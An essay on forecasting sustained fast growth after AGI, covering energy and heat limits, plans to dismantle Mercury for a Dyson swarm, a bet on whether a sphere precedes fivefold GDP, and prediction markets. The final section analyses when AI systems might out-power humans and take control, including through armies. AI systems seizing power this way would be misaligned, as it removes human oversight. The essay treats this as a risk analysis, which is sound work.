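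Many readers answered Karnofsky as economists answer Murphy, by saying that creative people can keep making life better without using more material. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, he accepts that this is conceivable. Someone might discover an experience so good that the market valued it at 10^71 times the world's current annual output. But a person indifferent to risk who valued it that highly compared with their own life would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If every atom in the galaxy were a person who took this gamble, they would probably all die.

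To be generous, he then assumes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of world output, and that every atom in the galaxy becomes a person who enjoys a whole year of such seconds. At 2% growth, the economy would reach that value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) If growth continued for another 1,200 years, the economy would have to be about 20 billion times more valuable than that.

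Karnofsky says this was "never meant to be a mathematical proof". He thinks anyone who learned to create so much value would know how to arrange matter in the best way, and would then approach the limits quickly instead of improving by 2% a year for thousands of years. This seems right if growth means life really becomes 2% more valuable every year, which he explicitly assumes.

The argument is weaker when applied to GDP as statisticians measure it. As in Trammell's model, chained GDP can grow at a steady rate forever without anyone ever valuing a later year's goods at 10^70 times the first year's. Published GDP could in principle keep growing at 2% a year long after growth in Karnofsky's sense had ended.

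We can't learn much about the next few decades from either version. If output grew 2% a year and energy efficiency kept improving at its present pace, waste heat would take about 700 years to warm the Earth by 6 °C. Karpathy can therefore make his forecast without discussing a Dyson sphere, but anyone who forecasts 30% growth has to discuss one, because growth that fast would reach the same limits within a lifetime.

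### What a forecast of sustained fast growth has to include

Erdil and Besiroglu think a shortage of energy or land is unlikely to block explosive growth. They estimate that energy use could rise about 1,000-fold and the area of built-up land about 100-fold. Their energy estimate is too cautious about sunlight, because it assumes that about a quarter as much reaches the Earth as does, and that the world's present energy use is about double the actual figure. But they also leave out waste heat, which would warm the planet by about 12 °C if energy use rose 1,000-fold, and this omission roughly cancels out the first error.

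They also considered how often new bottlenecks have appeared in the past. A simple statistical rule gave a 40% chance that another would appear before growth became ten times faster. They settled on a lower figure, partly because AI workers could multiply quickly.

The calculations support the claim that explosive growth could happen. Even if land limited output to 100 times its present level, the economy could grow 30% a year for more than 17 years. But they don't support a forecast that such growth would last for the rest of the century. If it began in 2040 and continued until 2100, output would rise almost 7-million-fold. If energy use rose in proportion, it would reach about 800 times the energy of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

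Anyone who forecasts growth this fast therefore has to say what happens when it reaches these limits. Twenty years at 30% would make the economy 190 times larger, and if energy use rose as much, waste heat would warm the Earth by about 2 °C. Growth could then level off, as Hammond expects, with people far richer than today. At 10% a year, the rate Sevilla and Edelman forecast for 2035, the economy would take about 66 years to reach the 6 °C threshold. Balbi and Lingam also raise the possibility that a civilisation keeps growing until it makes its planet uninhabitable.

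Output could also grow without a matching rise in energy use. To keep energy use constant while output grew 30% a year, energy use per unit of output would have to fall by 23% every year, about 20 times as fast as now. Robot factories that build more robot factories can't do this for long, because their growth consists of physical output. Growth would have to shift to better software, medicine or entertainment, and the landscape might then change much less than GDP.

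Alternatively, the economy can expand into space. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has cited the transition to a Type II civilisation as a reason for wanting to launch a constellation of AI data centres. The Sun's whole output is 31 doublings above the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so moving into space would allow about 82 more years of growth at 30% a year. But at that rate, waste heat would become dangerous after about 24 years, so heavy industry would have to start moving off the Earth before then. A forecaster who chooses this option is predicting that work on a Dyson swarm will begin within a generation of the start of explosive growth.

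## What building a Dyson swarm would take

Some AI researchers expect the technology for this very soon after AI takes over research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, imagines a vast population of superhuman AI systems inventing things much faster than people could. "A year or two into this process", she expects them to develop "truly sci-fi technologies", such as spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light and molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects atom by atom.

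Cotra's statement doesn't mention Dyson swarms, but travelling near the speed of light takes a lot of energy. Accelerating one kilogram to 99% of the speed of light takes about as much as humanity uses in eight hours. A 1,000-tonne ship would take almost 900 years of present energy use, so a civilisation that wanted a fleet would need to collect much more of the Sun's light.

### From superhuman research to heavy industry

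Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, that AI could pass three thresholds in each sector of the economy. AI reaches adequacy when machines could keep some output going without people, and parity when removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left. AI hasn't reached even adequacy in farming, because tractors would stand idle without people to operate them.

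In AI research, Ajeya Cotra thinks adequacy is very close, parity could follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI systems would need far less data than today's to learn new skills, including how to run robots, mines and chip factories. She expects physical production to follow, mainly as people install AI in enough places and factories make enough robots. She puts this step at one to two years in an interview summarised by 80,000 Hours (2026) in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*.

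In an essay for Epoch AI in July 2026, JS Denain and Anson Ho accept that AI systems might improve that quickly. They object that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI will be but hardly at all about how difficult each technology is to build. Their method is to choose one technology, state what AI is available and estimate how long development would take.

Their example of a technology is a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward. A forecaster might assume AI systems that can replace any remote worker and run on a single H100 chip. The number of systems, how fast they think and what machines they control may also matter.

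Denain and Ho know of only one public example, Binder's design for solar equipment that doubles in weeks. But people who weren't trying to forecast the effects of AI have already done much of the engineering work for a Dyson swarm.

### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They wanted to show how easily one civilisation could spread to other galaxies, which makes it more puzzling that nobody has reached ours. They calculate that launching small fusion-powered probes to every galaxy within reach would take the energy a Dyson swarm collects in about six hours.

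Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors would orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance. The material would come from Mercury itself, which is mostly metal and close to the Sun. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. They think the collectors are more likely to be films a thousandth of a millimetre thick, supported by a frame of stiffer struts.

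Machines on Mercury would dig up material and fire it into space with electromagnetic launchers. Factories in orbit would turn it into collectors, which would beam power back to the planet to launch more. Armstrong and Sandberg make these assumptions:

| Part of the plan | Assumption |
|---|---|
| First power source | 1 square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury |
| Captured sunlight that reaches Mercury as usable power | One third |
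| Share of that power that lifts material into space | One tenth |
| Time to make collectors and put them in orbit | 5 years |
| Share of the planet suitable for collectors | Half |

On these assumptions, Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass would leave in the last four years.

Pulling a uniform ball of mass *M* and radius *R* completely apart against its own gravity takes an energy of 3*GM*²/5*R*, where *G* is the gravitational constant. For Mercury, this binding energy is 1.8 × 10^30 joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 joules a second, so it produces that much in about 4,700 seconds, or 79 minutes. If only a thirtieth of the Sun's output went into lifting material, as the two efficiencies in the table imply, dismantling the planet would take 40 hours.

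The plan starts with only one square kilometre of panels, so nearly all the time goes into building up the power it needs. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, each square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts of sunlight. A third of this reaches the planet, and a tenth of that, or 300 watts, lifts material. Raising one kilogram to escape velocity takes about nine megajoules, so each square metre can launch about 1,050 kilograms a year. Half of that is usable, enough for about 135 square metres of new collector.

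A collector therefore launches enough material to replace itself in less than three days, but the factories take five years to turn that material into new collectors. The new collectors launch still more material, so the swarm grows exponentially. The equation linking delays to growth in Binder's work, *g* × exp(*gτ*) = *σ*, applies here too. With *σ* = 135 a year and *τ* = 5 years, the growth rate *g* is 0.98 a year, and the swarm doubles about every eight and a half months.

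The table applies this equation to other versions of the plan. For the original plan, the equation gives 36 years instead of 31, mainly because it assumes that lifting each kilogram takes nine megajoules, when lifting actually takes less energy as the planet shrinks.

| Version of the plan | Doubling time | Years to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year cycle | 8.5 months | 36 |
| Fifty-year cycle | 5 years | 240 |
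| Six-month cycle | 6 weeks | 6 |
| Five-week cycle | 2 weeks | 2 |
| Five-year cycle, ten times as much energy per kilogram | 13 months | 59 |

If the cycle takes ten times as long, the whole project takes only about seven times as long, because existing collectors keep launching material in the meantime. Energy matters less, since using ten times as much per kilogram adds only 23 years.

To finish the swarm within two years, robots would need to turn raw rock into working collectors in about five weeks. This would break no known law of physics, but it would probably require something like the nanotechnology that Cotra expects AI to develop during those same two years. Developing the technology in two years would be a much smaller achievement than finishing the swarm in that time.

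### What the 31 years leave out

Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule starts only once fully automated mines, launchers and factories exist. They assume that any task people can do can eventually be automated, and treat AI and self-copying machines as plausible over "the next few millennia". They think a major government could set up a small mining operation on Mercury with today's technology, without full automation, though it would be expensive and is unlikely to happen.

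Getting to Mercury also takes time. NASA's MESSENGER probe took six and a half years to reach orbit there, using the gravity of other planets to save fuel. At the plan's average weight per square metre, the first square kilometre of panels would weigh about 4,000 tonnes, and the robots would have to bring these panels with them or make them on Mercury.

The biggest omission is that the calculation tracks only the collectors and not the diggers, launchers and factories, which would have to multiply as well. If at least half of Mercury is removed in the last four years, the machines have to move about 4 × 10^19 tonnes a year, some 400 million times as much material as people now extract on Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg reply in general terms that scale is no obstacle for machines that build more machines. That is probably true eventually, but the time the equipment takes to copy itself could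 limit growth long before energy does.

Binder's estimates do include the mines and factories, but those are on Earth. The shortest doubling time in his central range is four months. Going from present energy use to the Sun's whole output requires about 44 doublings, so even at that rate the expansion would take almost 15 years. His calculation and Armstrong and Sandberg's rest on quite different assumptions, but both suggest the process would take decades, or perhaps a little less, once full automation exists.

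### Heat on Mercury and in the swarm

Another problem with the plan is that power beamed to Mercury heats the planet. The blogger thequantummilkman calculates in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* how hot it would get if all the Sun's power arrived there and turned into heat. A surface of area *A* and temperature *T* radiates *σAT*⁴ watts, where *σ* here is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^−8. Mercury's surface is about 7.5 × 10^13 square metres, so it would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to lose heat as fast as it arrived, far above the temperature at which the launchers would melt.

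The blogger estimates that Mercury would reach its maximum tolerable temperature about two decades into the schedule. After that, extra collectors wouldn't speed up the work, because the planet couldn't shed the heat from using their power. Launches would continue at a constant rate instead of growing exponentially. The table gives the time needed at different temperatures if each joule of lifting also produces one joule of heat. The last column is for a swarm that needs only the outer 1% of the planet's mass.

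| Surface temperature | Effect on materials | Years to lift all of Mercury | Years to lift 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Iron and rock stay solid | 13,400 | 220 |
| 2,000 K | Iron and much of the rock melt | 840 | 14 |
| 3,000 K | Iron and rock start to boil | 170 | 3 |
| 4,000 K | Almost every known solid melts | 52 | 0.9 |

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the power goes to lifting. If the rest turned into heat on the planet, every duration in the table would be nine times longer. Moving more of the processing into orbit would help, since factories there can radiate their heat straight into space.

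Thinner collectors are the best way around the problem. If half the material were usable, 1% of Mercury would make an iron sheet five thousandths of a millimetre thick, still five times as thick as the film Armstrong and Sandberg have in mind. The asteroid belt has about 0.7% of Mercury's mass, and its small bodies lose heat more easily and have little gravity to overcome, but they are spread over a huge region where sunlight is much weaker.

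The blogger also considers storing the heat inside the planet, but this would warm all of Mercury by more than one degree a second at full power. A more promising idea is to throw rock a few hundred metres up and catch it in a huge orbiting scoop. Most of the heat from the collision would end up in the scoop, away from the launch machinery. The heat objection makes the 31-year figure implausible for the whole planet, but it doesn't rule out a lighter swarm.

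The finished swarm also has to get rid of heat. The astronomer Wright explains that a Dyson sphere has to radiate away all the energy it captures, not just what its machines waste. The only exception is energy that leaves in another form, such as a radio beam or the motion of a departing spacecraft.

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would have to radiate about 9,000 watts from each square metre of its outer surface. A perfectly black surface does this at about 630 kelvin (360 °C), which is much too hot for ordinary computer chips. At twice the Earth's distance, the swarm would be cool enough for them, at 280 kelvin (7 °C), but it would need 27 times as much collecting area.

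For machines that can stand the heat, the extra area of a cooler swarm gains little. An ideal engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*_cold/*T*_hot of the heat it receives into work. The Sun's surface is at about 5,770 kelvin, so the limit is 89% for the hot swarm and 95% for the cool one. Wright finds that the best use of a given mass is generally a very small and hot Dyson sphere. A civilisation that wants to use ordinary electronics, or to live in its swarm, would have to use much more material or capture only part of the light.

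### Management, research and the last 1% of the work

Patel raised the Dyson sphere while discussing total factor productivity with Erdil and Besiroglu. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain, and it includes new technology and "better management". Patel asked, in stronger language, whether anyone could get to a Dyson sphere that way.

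Erdil answered that this wasn't their argument. He said nobody could build a Dyson sphere by adding only workers and machines, or by raising only productivity, because "you need to scale everything at once." Besiroglu pointed out that something can be necessary without being the main cause. A civilisation has to grow food before it can build a Dyson sphere, but more food won't produce one. He said that research and a larger economy are both necessary, but that neither is enough on its own.

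Erdil estimates that 1% more capital raises economic output by 0.3%. The Sun's power output is 19 trillion times present human energy use, and raising economic output by the same factor through capital alone would take about 10^44 times as much capital. The estimate isn't reliable over such a range, but the calculation illustrates the argument for scaling labour, capital and research together rather than relying on one input.

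They also think research depends on the rest of the economy. Patel's example was the Big Bang. Engineers improved radio during the Second World War, astronomers used the technology to build radio telescopes, and the telescopes picked up faint radiation left over from the early universe. A brilliant physicist in 1900 might have guessed at the Big Bang but couldn't have found that evidence. Similarly, AI systems on Earth could design excellent mining robots for Mercury, but they would probably learn a good deal from the first ones that broke down there.

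This is a good argument that intelligence alone wouldn't produce a swarm, but it doesn't show when one could be built. Cotra also expects AI systems to need factories, mines and robots, but she disagrees with Erdil and Besiroglu about how soon very capable AI could supply them.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robots and self-driving cars, debate when AI systems could keep themselves running and multiply if everyone died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

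Lee's main objection is about reliability. He once reported on small delivery robots that drove well and seemed about to become widespread. Six years later, the company behind them was much bigger but the robots still weren't common, and he suspects that repairs and low profits held them back. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid robot that can do everything a person can to 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair. Until then, he thinks companies will use specialised machines for 95% to 99% of a job and pay people to do the rest.

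Cotra thinks today's robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, so better AI would make existing designs much more useful. In Planned Obsolescence, she doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough. She also thinks AI systems might eventually replace robots and chips with microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours, as bacteria do. The Mercury plan would then take far less time, but nobody knows how to build such machines.

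Lee's argument is stronger for Mercury than for Earth. A factory in Ohio can be very productive if robots do 99% of the work and a technician does the rest, but Mercury would have no technician to free a jammed conveyor. Lee also worries about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that workers never write down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the textbooks. Cotra replies that AI systems could learn these skills through training or by trial and error. On Mercury they would have to rely mostly on trial and error, because nobody has ever worked there.

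### Exploratory engineering as a way to forecast

Armstrong and Sandberg call their approach exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. It has had some real successes. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. His equation gives the change in a rocket's speed as

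Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

where *v*ₑ is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ the mass at launch and *m*₁ the mass after burning the fuel. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres a second. Burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen produces exhaust at about 4.5 kilometres a second, so a rocket needs to start with about 12 times its final mass, ignoring air resistance. Gunpowder gives about one kilometre a second at best, and the ratio would be about 73,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell which fuels would work without building a rocket.

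Arthur C. Clarke, later famous for his science fiction, proposed in 1945 that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio, television and telephone signals around almost the whole world. The first satellite in such an orbit was launched about 19 years later. Clarke was right about the orbits, but he expected the satellites to need human crews.

Denain and Ho use both cases to defend the method, and admit that they chose examples to support their point. A full list of failed attempts might be much less encouraging. Armstrong and Sandberg's sources include two designs from 1980, NASA's for a lunar factory that copies itself and Robert Freitas's for a self-copying star probe. Neither machine has been built 46 years later. Someone who had used these designs to predict the technology of 2026 would have been badly wrong, though this doesn't show that either machine is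 impossible.

Tsiolkovsky and Clarke also had easier problems. Each asked whether something could work at all, and could get most of the answer from a few well-understood equations. How long a swarm takes to build depends on how quickly thousands of unfamiliar machines can copy and repair themselves, which we can't work out from physics alone. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge this difference, writing that it is fairly easy to show that a device is compatible with known physics and much harder to estimate when anyone could build it.

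The timing hardly matters for their purpose, because a civilisation that needed 30,000 years to build a swarm instead of 31 would still have had plenty of time to reach us from another galaxy. But it matters a great deal for deciding whether Cotra is right about the years after AGI.

Denain and Ho suggest a weaker test to answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If an engineer shows that a billion AI systems, each as good as a top human expert, could build a swarm in 20 years, then a billion smarter systems could do it at least as fast. If the human-level systems couldn't do it, smarter ones still might, but people would at least know which extra ability the forecast depended on. By this test, the Mercury plan is good evidence that a swarm doesn't need new physics or an impossible amount of material, but weak evidence for any particular date.

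### Solar power and computing in orbit in late 2026

Wright's estimate of the solar panels people had put into orbit by 2023 implies an output of roughly 27 megawatts at 20% efficiency. In November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million orbital data centres, known as Starmind. The licence requires all of them to be deployed by 2040, according to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026). Heffernan (2026), in *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, puts the full constellation's capacity at 175 gigawatts. This roughly fits the 150 kilowatts per satellite that SpaceX announced in June for its first design, AI1. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) calls the economics unproven. Liang (2026), in *Musk targets 3Q27 launch for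 Nvidia-powered space data centers*, reports that Elon Musk is aiming for a first launch in the third quarter of 2027.

The full constellation would use a little under 1% as much power as humanity does now, and that power would have to double about 51 times to match the Sun's whole output. It would have nearly 60 times as much power as the square kilometre of panels that starts the Mercury plan. But the satellites would power computers instead of mines and launchers, and SpaceX would have to build every one on Earth.

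## A bet on whether a Dyson sphere comes before a fivefold rise in GDP

In 2025 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, bet Gabriel Weil that humanity would build a Dyson sphere before real GDP rose fivefold. *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024) introduces Weil as a law professor at Touro who has written about using tort law, the law of liability for harm, against catastrophic risks.

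The LessWrong post *Which occurs first* counts the sphere as built when "the total power consumption of humanity" exceeds 17 exawatts (17 million terawatts). This is about 850,000 times present energy use, which the post rounds to a million. For GDP, the post starts from average American growth of 3.2% a year between 1929 and 2024. At that rate, world output would rise fivefold in about 51 years, by around 2076.

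The post moves from American to world GDP without explaining which one decides the bet. Suppose one country produces a quarter of world output and grows 30% a year while the rest of the world grows 2%. Its own GDP would rise fivefold in about six years, but world GDP would take nearly eleven. The post also gives no stakes, odds or end date.

### The threshold of 17 exawatts

Seventeen exawatts is about one part in 22 million of the Sun's output, so the world could pass the threshold without building a sphere in Dyson's sense. Power from fusion reactors would also count, so it could do so without building any collectors around the Sun.

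The threshold is still very high, at 100 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Balbi and Lingam's formula for waste heat implies that using that much power on the ground would heat the Earth's surface to about 720 °C, hot enough to melt aluminium. Nearly all the industry would therefore have to be in space.

The table compares the bet's threshold with some alternatives, assuming that energy use grows steadily from today's level.

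| Threshold | Power in exawatts | Doublings needed | Years at 3.2% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 0.17 | 13 | 288 | 35 |
| The bet | 17 | 20 | 433 | 52 |
| 1% of the Sun's output | 3.8 million | 37 | 825 | 99 |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 million | 44 | 971 | 117 |

Choosing a different row changes the date by decades or centuries, but not which event comes first. A fivefold rise in GDP takes only 2.3 doublings, or about six years at 30% growth.

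A much looser definition of a Dyson sphere could change which comes first. If a swarm counted as soon as someone started building it, a judge might accept SpaceX's planned constellation of orbital data centres, which has to be in place by 2040. With GDP growing 3.2% a year, a fivefold rise would still be decades away, so the LessWrong author could win the bet with entirely ordinary growth.

### Why GDP should come first

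One commenter on the post expected that building a Dyson sphere would itself imply "an economic expansion far beyond 5x". The doublings support this if output and energy use grow together. GDP would then reach five times its present level when energy use reached about 100 terawatts, which would still have to grow another 170,000-fold to reach the threshold.

The commenter also suggested modelling an Earth that grows in some familiar way while all human activity in space goes into building the sphere. They proposed basing the construction on a scene from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which robots take Mercury apart. As a rough estimate, the swarm in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, with its five-year cycle for making collectors, would deliver 17 exawatts after about 25 years. By then, an Earth economy growing 3.2% a year would be 2.2 times its present size.

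GDP would then stay below the fivefold mark only if the swarm added less than 2.8 times today's world output. Seventeen exawatts is about 150 billion billion kilowatt-hours a year. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, that energy would be worth more than 10,000 times today's world output of roughly $120 trillion a year. To keep GDP below the mark, the price would have to be below about two ten-thousandths of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

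This is only a rough comparison, because GDP leaves out the energy that businesses use to make other products. But it does include new collectors and factories as investment, and the swarm would need many of them. At anything like today's prices, Weil would easily win the bet.

### How the order could reverse

The LessWrong author thought that people overestimate how hard a Dyson sphere is compared with a fivefold rise in GDP, but did not explain how one could come without the other. For the Dyson sphere to come first, energy use must rise 850,000-fold before GDP rises fivefold, so on a logarithmic scale it must grow at least 8.5 times as fast as GDP. If energy use grew 30% a year and GDP kept to its historical 3.2%, the two would occur within about a year of each other.

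Chained GDP makes such a gap possible because it gives little weight to goods whose prices collapse. Suppose that for 20 years the industry that builds the swarm doubles its output annually and everything else grows 2% a year. GDP would stay below the fivefold mark if the industry's share of spending averaged less than about 9%. To keep the share that low, the price of its products would have to fall by almost half every year. This is hard to believe while people are eagerly investing in the swarm, since they would spend a large part of their income on it. It is easier to imagine once the machines can copy themselves with almost no purchased inputs.

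At that stage, statisticians might not count the machines' output at all. Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky planned for this in a separate bet about AI and growth, described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Caplan will try to count "weird" production that official figures leave out, such as things that autonomous AI systems build in space and no human buys or sells. The LessWrong post has no such rule. But if AI systems aren't part of the human economy, their energy use may not count as humanity's either. The sphere would come first in this way only if a judge counted the machines' energy use but not their output.

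The human economy could also collapse while AI systems carried on building. A temporary collapse would make little difference, because halving GDP would add only one doubling to the growth required, and energy would otherwise lag by about 17 doublings. A permanent collapse could reverse the order, since an AI civilisation could pass 17 exawatts with no human GDP left to measure. The winner would probably be unable to collect in that case. Whether the AI civilisation's power use counted would again depend on the wording, because the bet refers to the power consumption "of humanity".

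A change in prices alone seems less likely to put the Dyson sphere first than a collapse or a gap in the accounts. In either of those two cases, the sphere would come first because GDP had stopped measuring the economy that built it, which would not show that a sphere is easier to build than an economy five times the size of today's.

### Dates under five growth rates

The table gives dates for both events if each growth rate begins in January 2030 and continues without interruption. The middle columns are based on the assumption that GDP and energy use grow at the same rate. The last column allows the two rates to differ and shows how slowly measured GDP would have to grow for the sphere to come first.

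| Growth in energy use per year | Fivefold GDP | 17 exawatts | Sphere comes first if GDP growth is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2111 | 2719 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2046 | 2173 | 1.1% |
| 30% | 2036 | 2082 | 3.1% |
| 100% (annual doubling) | 2032 | 2049 | 8.5% |
| 700% (rapid technological takeoff) | 2030 | 2036 | 28% |

Annual doubling is close to several estimates of what automated industry could do. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that robots could double their numbers in about a year with current physical technology and abundant AI labour. It adds that if robots became twice as easy to make, their growth rate would also double. The takeoff row assumes a doubling every four months, the fastest rate in Binder's central range. Cotra expects new technology that could make growth faster still. If energy use doubled every month, it would pass 17 exawatts in 20 months.

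The later dates don't include the time needed to move industry into space, and the date in the slowest row is probably far too early for the sphere. If energy efficiency keeps improving at its present pace, an economy growing 2% a year would need more than 1,500 years to reach the threshold.

The faster physical growth is, the more easily the sphere could come before a fivefold rise in measured GDP. In the 2% row, that would require GDP to stagnate for centuries. In the takeoff row, GDP could grow 25% a year, faster than any large economy has ever grown for long, and the sphere would still come first.

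### Observations that would separate the scenarios

Five years of growth would be enough to tell most of these scenarios apart. Energy use would be about 1.1 times its starting level at 2% annual growth, 1.6 times at 10%, 3.7 times at 30%, and 32 times with annual doubling. The best early sign that the Dyson sphere might come first would be energy use growing much faster than GDP for several years, but so far it has grown more slowly.

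A more carefully written bet will test the faster scenarios by the end of 2033. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet that US real GDP per head would rise at least 15% within a single year. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet against them. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) lists stakes of $60,000 for MacAskill's side and $240,000 for Moll's, so MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%.

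The terms name the official data series and compare each quarter with the highest one recorded at least a year earlier, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count. The population includes only human beings, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. Without that rule, a country could add a billion AI systems to its population and report a fall in output per head during a boom. The bet settles as soon as a qualifying quarter appears, but results between 14.5% and 15.5% must wait for the bureau's third estimate.

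Sustained growth of 10% would not win this bet for MacAskill's side, but 30% would if it began early enough and population growth stayed low. His side could still lose during an industrial explosion if prices changed in the way Trammell describes. A bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders reduces that risk by counting energy consumption as well as output. According to *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett can win if either gross world product or world primary energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by January 2043.

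Where people use the energy matters too. A terawatt of industrial power in space would be only a twentieth of the world's present energy use, but nearly six times the capacity of SpaceX's full planned constellation. It would suggest that the economy could grow past the Earth's heat limit, which more data centres on the ground would not, however quickly companies built them.

### Forecasts of a Dyson swarm

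Forecasters think a Dyson swarm soon after AGI is very unlikely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, will_aldred (2024) asked, *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* The swarm would not have to be finished by then. In November 2025 the combined forecast of 46 people was 0.3%, down from 1% in December 2024, when Metaculus had 37 forecasts.

The same site's forecasts of growth are much less cautious. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual* (2024) has a median of 9.45%, with the middle half of forecasts between 3.9% and 23.3%. At the median rate, GDP would rise fivefold in about 18 years. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?* (2024) has a median of 422,000 terawatt-hours a year, about 2.4 times present use. Earlier forecasts gave only a 0.4% chance of more than 100 million terawatt-hours,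 and the bet's threshold is about 1,500 times that figure. These forecasters expect AGI to bring something like China's growth rate, with energy use still more than 18 doublings below the threshold.

Only 28 to 46 people answered each of these questions, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight. The five-year limit also partly explains the low chance of a swarm, since a forecaster who expected construction to begin ten years after AGI would answer no.

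Manifold, a site where people trade predictions with play money, has a market covering longer periods, *In what year will human civilization build a Dyson Sphere?* The structure must capture at least 1% of the Sun's output, about 220,000 times the bet's threshold. In December 2025, traders gave a 4% chance of one before 2050, 25% before 2100 and 41% before 2200. These figures include futures in which people no longer control the economy, because a sphere built by rogue AI would count.

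Manifold's prices are not very consistent. Related markets gave a 12% chance of a Dyson sphere before 2075 but only 11% before 2100, which can't both be right if they use the same definition. For 2200, one market gave 55% and another gave 41%. Such differences can persist when few people trade and the payoff is decades away.

Being able to build a swarm is a much easier condition to meet than having built one. *When we will have an AI capable of building a Dyson Sphere?* reports that Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance of such an AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, define the ability more carefully. They give a 75% chance that people or their AI successors could capture 1% of the Sun's output by 2055 if they started in 2045. For this ability to count, credible experts would have to be more than 95% confident that the project would succeed, but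 nobody would need to have started it.

Ren and Khoja also give a 75% chance that world GDP will double within some four-year period ending by 2040, and a 40% chance that energy use will exceed 100 times its present level by then. They therefore consider rapid GDP growth more likely than a vast increase in energy use, as Weil's side of the bet would suggest. But their energy forecast explicitly includes futures in which humanity is extinct and AI systems use the power, which is one way the increase in energy use could come before the rise in GDP.

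### Kokotajlo's test of physical power

For someone worried about human control, both events in the bet may come too late to be useful. Patel told Erdil and Besiroglu that Kokotajlo's question is when the AI economy will have more cumulative physical power than people. Erdil asked why anyone would imagine a separate AI economy. Patel answered that AI systems could gain control while remaining part of the ordinary economy. The Spanish relied on local labour to mine silver in the Americas, and the East India Company depended on Indian workers, but both still took power.

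Erdil accepted that AI systems would eventually drive most of the economy and could probably take over if they coordinated, but he doubted that this ability showed what they would do. The United States could easily invade Guatemala, he said, but it doesn't. The example shows that a power imbalance need not lead to conquest, but it offers little reassurance to the weaker side, which still depends on the stronger side's restraint. Kokotajlo's test identifies when people would start to depend on that restraint, not when AI systems would use their power.

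The test is harder to apply than either half of the Weil bet because it depends on who controls the machines. If "physical power" meant energy use, machines would have passed the test long ago, since human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 0.8 terawatts in total, while people's machines and buildings use about 20 terawatts. Counting robots would not settle who controlled an automated factory, which might belong to a company, take orders from an AI system and have an emergency switch that a human guard can reach.

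Location could matter as well as numbers. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that whoever dominates the solar system will dominate economically, because so little of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. But it predicts that space resources would let a country lock in an existing lead rather than create one, unless the race for space is winner-takes-all. The same reasoning would apply to AI systems that controlled most of the industry in space.

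A simple case shows how early Kokotajlo's condition could be met. Suppose AI systems control an automated sector that starts at 0.1% of world output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows 2% a year. Prices stay fixed, and the sector's energy use grows in proportion to its output. After about ten years, the sector produces as much as the rest of the world, and total output is about 2.5 times its starting level. Total output reaches five times its starting level less than two years later, but energy use doesn't pass 17 exawatts until about year 30. If the sector made mostly weapons, or if AI systems gained control of existing armies, the balance of power could shift well before year ten, while world GDP was still growing at a fairly ordinary rate.
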